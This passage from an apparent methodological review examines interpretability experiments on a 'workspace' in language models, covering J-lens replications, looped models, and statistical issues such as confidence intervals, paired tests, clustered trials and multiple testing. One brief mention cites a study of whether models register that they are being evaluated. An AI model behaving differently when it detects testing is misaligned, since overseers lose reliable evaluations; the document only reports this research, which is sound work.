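*JLence* suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models. But its Gemma ablation removed one fixed set of directions, while Gurnee and colleagues break each internal state into its own sparse set of J-lens vectors, so the difference in methods could also explain the result. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports selective use of workspace content in two models with only 2.6 and 3.5 billion parameters. These models have an unusual design, so the conflict isn't decisive, but it makes size alone a doubtful explanation.

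*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a more complete failure. The J-lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This result agrees with the original study, where the J-lens also did worse on this measure through most of Claude's layers.

The post's other test is more relevant because the J-lens also counts later words. It scored both lenses on the text one to five tokens further ahead, and the J-lens again scored worse. The reported gap was 8 to 9 nats (a unit of log-probability) in the small model and 5.0 to 7.3 in the medium one. The gap was therefore smaller in the medium model at every distance, although the author says it widened with model size. It grew only with the distance ahead. Predicting upcoming text is also different from naming an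 unspoken intermediate, and the post did not test report, reasoning or any other workspace function.

A reader's comment under *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* addresses Nanda's worry about false positives. The commenter used a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect whether a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data and 0.591 on controls where there was nothing to detect. The commenter calls the control score chance, but its interval runs from 0.532 to 0.659, so the score is slightly above chance if chance is 0.5 on this measure.

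### When the lens is aimed at the wrong layer

Wang and Reid's two small models reuse their layers. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times in each forward pass, and Huginn, which Rahbar also tested, runs a block of four layers 16 times between a fixed beginning and end. Wang and Reid compared them with Qwen 3.6 27B, which has 64 ordinary layers, and fitted every lens on the same 1,000 texts.

Wang and Reid first fitted a lens by measuring effects on the final state, as in the original method. In Ouro, this lens showed mostly punctuation during the first three loops. They then fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the new lenses showed "Italy" from the second loop onward. A researcher who used only the first lens would have concluded that the workspace exists only in the last loop, or perhaps that Ouro barely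 has one.

The first lens failed because Ouro encodes content afresh in each loop. Its developers trained it to have a readable prediction at the end of every loop, and an average linear map cannot capture how "Italy" is converted from there into the next loop's encoding. A lens in Qwen could read "Italy" across 39 layers, while those in Ouro could not read it across 32 to 60 layers when a loop boundary lay between, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. In Huginn, a lens could read content only from about the last two passes before its target. Concepts seemed to accumulate with depth when the lenses had unevenly spaced targets, but the trend disappeared when Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every pass.

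Interventions can fail in a similar way. In Ouro, each loop tends to rebuild the original content, so a change has to be repeated in every remaining loop. In another experiment, ablating one direction had no effect, but ablating ten did. Researchers should therefore check that an intervention removed the content before reporting that a model does not use it.

### What an inference to larger models requires

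Relative depth is a reasonable way to compare layers across ordinary transformers. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through a 28-layer model but only 48% of the way through a 42-layer one. *JLence* therefore swapped countries in layers 9 to 19 of the shorter models and 14 to 29 of the longer one, roughly the middle third in both. Wang and Reid's results show that researchers comparing looped models also have to match each layer's distance from the lens's target.

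Researchers should run the same test on several sizes of one model family, and preferably on more than one family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which studies whether models register that someone is testing them, used five Gemma 3 models from 0.27 to 27 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion. Comparing sizes within a family separates the effect of size from that of family much better than comparing a small Qwen with a large Gemma. But the study left out Qwen because its results were anomalous, citing earlier reports of contaminated benchmarks. The exclusion may be justified, but it limits the conclusion to the remaining families.

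Task accuracy also has to be comparable. In a hypothetical test of 100 two-hop questions, a small model gets 30 right and a large one gets 90 right. Swapping the intermediate answer redirects 24 of the small model's correct answers and 72 of the large model's. Over all questions, the swap's success rates are 24% and 72%, which looks like a big effect of size. Among the questions each model gets right, both rates are 80%.

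Limiting the comparison to correct answers probably selects the easiest questions, because those are the ones a small model gets right, and easy questions are the most likely to have shortcuts. Nanda's two-hop result on Qwen may be an example. The questions need to be easy enough for the smallest model to answer but hard enough that it can't answer them by association, and some tasks may have no such questions.

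Failing to find a mechanism in a model that cannot do the task at all is almost no evidence about models that can. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira, and "Italy" became more prominent in its J-space from loop to loop. Huginn answered "the Euro", and words related to Italy occurred in only five places across its 67 measured layers. The missing intermediate helps explain the wrong answer, because without "Italy" the model has little to use except the association between "2002", "currency" and the euro. This result doesn't show that Huginn has no workspace, or that a larger model of the same design would fail to represent Italy. On an easier prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Huginn's readout showed "Tokyo" within the first three passes.

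A null result is more informative when the model does the task well, the lens detects other intermediates in the same layers, and a strong intervention on the proposed step does not change the answer. The model must then be producing the answer in some other way.

Even consistent results cover only the model sizes tested, so applying them to other sizes requires a reason to expect the mechanism to persist. For 1-back and induction heads the reason is fairly strong, because keeping track of earlier tokens directly helps a model of any size predict the next one. Nanda gives a comparable argument for a shared store. If many circuits produce or use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them all to represent it with the same direction. He adds that circuits that pass a concept only to each other may not use the shared direction. A larger model has room for more of these separate connections,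 and it may have memorised more two-hop answers outright. The argument is therefore a reason to expect some shared store in larger models, but it provides no estimate of how much of their reasoning would use it.

Similar readouts across models might also reflect the lens more than the models. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out that the J-lens favours features they call coherent. Roughly, a small change to a coherent feature has a large effect by the end of the network, and the effect is similar at different positions. When they varied the coherence of features in an artificial task, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. They take no position on whether coherent features have to belong to a workspace. If many networks have such features for reasons unrelated to a workspace, the J-lens will show meaningful words in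 all of them. Repeating tests of selectivity and flexible use is therefore more valuable than repeating readouts.

### Choosing a model to study

| | Small open models | Large open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GPT-2, Pythia | Qwen 3.6 27B, Llama 3.1 405B | Claude |
| Several seeds | Yes, for some | Rarely | None that outsiders can use |
| Who can look inside | Anyone with a laptop | Groups with enough computing power | Only the developer |
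| Main weakness | Often cannot do the task | Hard to tell a general mechanism from a quirk of one training run | Outsiders cannot check the results |

Researchers can readily study the effect of the seed only in small models. Each small Pythia model has nine seeds, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that a Stanford group trained. The same paper lists OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which are useful for comparing sizes within a family. Nobody has reported a J-space experiment over several seeds of a model that can answer two-hop questions, so it is unknown how much the result would vary if a developer trained the same model again.

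Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. Nanda fitted a rough lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts and about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. It seemed to perform reasonably, though his team did not check it closely. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has others for models up to about 280 billion parameters. Someone still has to run the swaps and ablations with these lenses. So far, the most detailed tests on a large open model, by Nanda and by Wang and Reid, both used Qwen 3.6 27B, so they check the experiments independently but cover only one model.

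A closed model may be the most capable one available and the one whose behaviour people most want to understand. Its developer can use it to test claims that would be meaningless in GPT-2. Anthropic released its J-lens code and many of its test prompts, so outsiders can repeat the method on open models but not on Claude. If their results differ from Anthropic's, they can't tell why.

An experiment on introspection ran into this problem. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had reported that Claude models sometimes notice when a researcher adds a concept's vector to their internal states. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes a repeat of the test on an open model with 405 billion parameters, which never detected an added concept in 400 trials. The author tentatively attributes this to a difference in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an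 assistant. But Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, so the results could also differ because Claude is larger. A commenter on the post proposes a further test on Claude that could help settle the matter, but says only someone at Anthropic could run it.

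## How many prompts and how many models

The introspection test on Llama-3.1-405B produced no detections in 400 trials. If the trials were independent, the model's true detection rate under those conditions is very probably below 1%. But all 400 trials used the same model, so they count as only one observation for a claim about large open models in general. Another 4,000 trials would make the estimate for Llama-3.1-405B more precise without showing how other models would perform.

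In statistics, a claim's unit of analysis is whatever the claim generalises over. Testing one model on many prompts supports a claim about that model on prompts of that kind, but a claim about models in general needs a sample of models. Error bars can describe variation across prompts or across models, so the author checklist attached to Trott's paper includes an item for stating which source of variation they capture, such as the starting point of training or the split between training and test data.

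### What a success rate averages over

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers define exactly what they are estimating before they report a number from an intervention. The definition has to name a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. For a swap experiment it would be

success rate = average of S(x, i) over prompts x and swaps i,

where S is 1 if the answer changes as predicted and 0 if it does not. Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts and picked each new concept at random from the same category as the old one. The swap worked on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are estimates for factual prompts like those 50 and for swaps within a category. Harder prompts or stronger swaps would define a different quantity, which might have a very different value.

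### What fifty prompts can show

If each prompt counts as one trial, 70% means 35 successes in 50. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. For an observed rate p over n trials, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval is about 56–81% for Sonnet and 40–67% for Haiku, so Sonnet's true rate could be anywhere from little more than half to about four in five. If Sonnet had the same 70% success rate on 200 prompts, the interval would be 63–76%. Halving the width takes about four times as many prompts.

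Larger differences can be detected with fewer prompts. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 90 two-hop prompts and split the vector for each intermediate concept into its J-space component and the rest. Swapping the J-space component redirected 61% of answers, and swapping the rest redirected 28%. The intervals, about 51–71% and 20–38%, don't overlap, so 90 prompts were enough to show a clear difference.

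The researchers also describe the 61% as matching the 60% they got from swapping the J-lens vectors themselves. With 90 prompts, and without comparing the results prompt by prompt, the true rates could still differ by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. To show that two methods work equally well, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would be negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check that the method does not find one.

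### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The intervals for Haiku and Sonnet overlap, but the models may still differ. Both models were tested on the same 50 prompts, and some prompts are probably easier to redirect than others in any model. A paired test removes this shared variation by comparing the models prompt by prompt.

The comparison depends only on prompts where the swap works in one model but not the other. If the two models were equally easy to redirect, each of these prompts would be like a coin flip, so the p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in that many flips. The swap worked on eight more prompts in Sonnet than in Haiku, but several splits could produce that difference.

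| Swap works only in Sonnet | Swap works only in Haiku | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 prompts | 0 prompts | 0.008 |
| 12 prompts | 4 prompts | 0.08 |
| 23 prompts | 15 prompts | 0.26 |

An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.10 in every row because it uses only the totals. A reader therefore cannot judge from the two percentages alone how strong the evidence for a difference is.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and reporting the differences with their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Wang (2025) found paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

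### Eight out of eight

Some of the experiments on Claude used far fewer prompts. The test that exchanged "Spanish" for "French" used eight passages, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the named language followed the swap on essentially every trial. Suppose it did so in all eight. To find the lower end of an exact 95% interval, we look for the true rate that would produce eight successes in a row only 2.5% of the time:

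p⁸ = 0.025, so p = 0.63.

The swap might therefore fail on more than a third of similar passages. (The Wilson formula puts the lower end at 68%, since different methods disagree somewhat when samples are this small.)

Eight passages can still be enough to compare naming the language with continuing the passage. If the swap changed the named language in all eight passages and the language of the continuation in none, the two tasks would differ in the same direction every time, and the p-value would be 0.008. That is good evidence that this model uses the vector differently in the two tasks, but eight passages are too few to show how reliable either result is.

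### Trials that resemble each other

All of these calculations assume independent trials. Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 swaps in their test of flexible generalisation, and 76 (40%) succeeded. But they used only 16 templates, such as "the capital of France is", with 12 swaps in each. If the model handles one template badly, all 12 swaps in that template are likely to fail.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. With clusters of m trials and a correlation of ρ between trials in the same cluster, it is

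design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. The 192 trials then carry as much information as about 45 independent ones (192/4.3), so the interval around 40% widens from 33–47% to 27–54%.

The 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, and the published results suggest that it is too low. The swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, none of 48 with number words, and 34 of the 96 with months and animals. If we treat these four categories as the clusters, ρ is at least about 0.47, and the experiment gives no more information than about eight independent trials would. The overall success rate of 40% then mostly reflects which categories the researchers included. The rates for each category are more useful, because they show that the swap works very well for countries and not at all for number words at ordinary strength.

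Ordinary evaluations can also understate standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that standard errors can more than triple once researchers account for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small, which would make the correct standard error about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one. In the template example the factor is √4.3, or about 2.1.

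To estimate uncertainty in the success rate, researchers can repeatedly draw 16 templates at random from the original 16, with replacement, keeping each template along with all its trials, and recalculate the rate each time. Drawing individual trials instead would treat 12 uses of one template as 12 independent pieces of evidence.

### A tiny p-value from eleven models

The same mistake is much more serious when the clusters are models. Rahbar reports that transformers have a higher Ignition Index (a measure of how abruptly a probe's accuracy rises from layer to layer) than state-space models, with p < 10⁻¹³. That p-value comes from pooling individual curve fits. Each model contributed 42 fits, from seven tasks at six signal strengths, so the test compares 378 transformer fits with 84 fits from just two state-space models, both Mamba.

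The paper's abstract gives the number of models as 11, but the main text gives it as 12. The table of models lists nine feedforward transformers, two state-space models and Huginn, the model with repeated layers. The shuffled-label control covered only 11 because the Huginn run exceeded its time limit, which may explain the figure in the abstract. The comparison between transformers and state-space models also excludes Huginn, so it uses 11 models.

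A permutation test can treat the model as the unit. If architecture made no difference, each of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 models would be equally likely to carry the label "state-space". The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/55, or about 0.018, which occurs if the two Mamba models have the two lowest scores. Adding more tasks cannot lower this limit.

The actual result is less extreme, because the Mamba models have the second- and fourth-lowest scores. Their ranks add up to 6, and six of the 55 possible pairs have a sum of 6 or less, so the p-value is 6/55, or about 0.11. A test on the scores themselves gives 5/55, or about 0.09.

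A permutation test on single models treats related models as independent, but the 11 models belong to only four families. The Mamba family has the lowest average of the four, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). For a test on single models to reach p < 10⁻¹³, it would need about 24 models of each kind, with perfect separation between the two kinds.

The architectures may still differ in Ignition Index. With only two state-space models, the study was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large and consistent. A third state-space model with a low score would be stronger evidence of a difference than a hundred more tasks run on the same models.

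### More prompts or more models

How to divide effort between prompts and models depends on how much models differ. Suppose researchers test M models, each on its own n prompts. The standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(σ²(models)/M + σ²(prompts)/(M × n)),

where the first variance is between models and the second is between prompts in the same model. More prompts reduce only the second term.

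Suppose the true success rates of different models average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Testing two models on 50 prompts each estimates that average with a standard error of about 8.4 points. Using 5,000 prompts per model reduces the standard error only to 7.1, while testing eight models on 50 prompts each reduces it to 4.2.

Results from AFGW, the small language model with a built-in workspace, show how much models can differ. If He and Wu's 2,048 transplant cases were independent trials, the main models' hybrid rate of 97.2% would have an interval of about 96–98%. But the four models trained on a quarter as many groups of worlds reached only 61–73%. The transplant clearly worked in all eight models, so the finding held for those with less training, but the interval would have predicted their rates very poorly.

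A mixed-effects model can account for several kinds of clustering at once. For the swaps, it might take the form

log-odds of success = overall level + effect of architecture + model effect + template effect + concept effect.

The last three terms vary at random from one model, template or concept to the next, and the analysis estimates how much. The uncertainty in the estimated effect of architecture then depends on the number of models as well as the number of trials. The analysis needs enough models to estimate how much they vary, and two models of one kind are too few. For the Ignition Index, averaging each model's 42 fits and comparing the 11 averages would be simpler and would correctly treat the model as the unit of analysis.

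### Choices made after seeing the results

The calculations above also assume that the researchers did not choose what to report by looking at the results. Suppose a researcher tries a swap at 25 layers and four strengths, for a total of 100 combinations. If the swap has no effect anywhere, about five combinations will still have p < 0.05 on average. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points to a similar problem in circuit research, where researchers screen thousands of neurons, and suggests that statisticians develop multiple-testing methods for it.

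Choosing the best strength exaggerates real effects too. If ten strengths each have a true success rate of 20%, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 50 prompts, the best of them will show about 29% on average. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts into Claude, asked it what it detected, and gave the result for each kind of vector at its most effective strength. This probably makes the individual rates somewhat too high, but the comparison between J-space and non-J-space vectors is fairer, because both were tested at their best strength. The non-J-space vectors produced few reports even at strengths several times larger.

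Selecting prompts by the model's original performance causes regression to the mean. In the test where Claude had to avoid naming an implied country, the researchers kept only the 63 items on which it avoided the name at least 85% of the time. Some of those items would have passed partly by luck, so almost any disturbance could make performance look worse. But regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the result, because ablating another concept's vector had a much smaller effect on the same items.

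The experimenters also had to choose which layers to count as the workspace. Their range ends about 92% of the way through the model, and they call their judgement about this late boundary "somewhat post-hoc". They based it on several statistics that change at about the same depth, which is better than picking the layers where a swap worked. Still, anyone repeating the experiments on another model should fix the range before running the swaps.

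Researchers can also choose when to stop testing. If there is no real effect, a researcher who checks the p-value at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will still report one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Asiaee developed a method for interpretability experiments that stays valid when researchers monitor results as they come in, or direct further tests towards suspected failures. Asiaee applied it to circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

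Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the layer and strength on one set of prompts and reporting the result on a held-out set. Splitting 50 prompts in half leaves a wide interval, about 52–86% for 18 successes in 25, but new prompts are usually easy to write. Circuits also need held-out prompts, because they can change considerably when researchers resample the prompts used to find them. Méloux and colleagues warn that relying on a single unstable estimate can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

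Before evaluating the main AFGW models, He and Wu fixed the test questions, the packet to replace and the measures of success. They counted every question in the test set, including those a model got wrong without any intervention. They used the four models with less training for confirmation, following a plan they fixed before training those models. These models helped check whether the results came from a lucky training run, and a second set of worlds helped check whether they came from a lucky choice of questions.

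Planning a study in advance helps only if the researchers follow the plan and the plan uses the right unit of analysis. Rahbar stated four hypotheses in advance and reported that most of them failed, which makes the study easier to judge. But the design included three ways of weakening the input (masking, adding noise and replacing words), and the main results use only masking. Rahbar expects the three methods to agree but does not report the comparison. The pooled test behind p < 10⁻¹³ was also part of the design, so fixing it in advance did not correct the unit of analysis.

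### When one model is enough

One model is enough to establish an existence claim, such as "a language model can compute and use an intermediate result that it never writes." The experiment on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in which a transplanted pointer made the model retrieve a different drink, is good evidence for this claim. More prompts help rule out a fluke, and control experiments help rule out other explanations.

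One model can also refute a universal claim. The network that hardly used its broadcast shows that building a workspace into an architecture does not guarantee that its modules will share information through it.

Claims about most or all models require testing far more models. Suppose researchers could draw models at random and found a workspace in every one. The table gives the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of all models that have a workspace.

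| Models tested, all with a workspace | Lower bound on the share of models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 11 | 72% |
| 36 | 90% |

In practice, researchers don't choose models at random. Gurnee and colleagues tested three Claude models, all from one developer, so the 29% overstates what their three successes show about other developers' models.

Claims about trends with model size also need several models. The same researchers report that Claude's ability to hold a concept in mind when instructed tends to increase with model size. Three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, however many prompts each was tested on. For four models the chance is 1 in 24, and for five it is 1 in 120.
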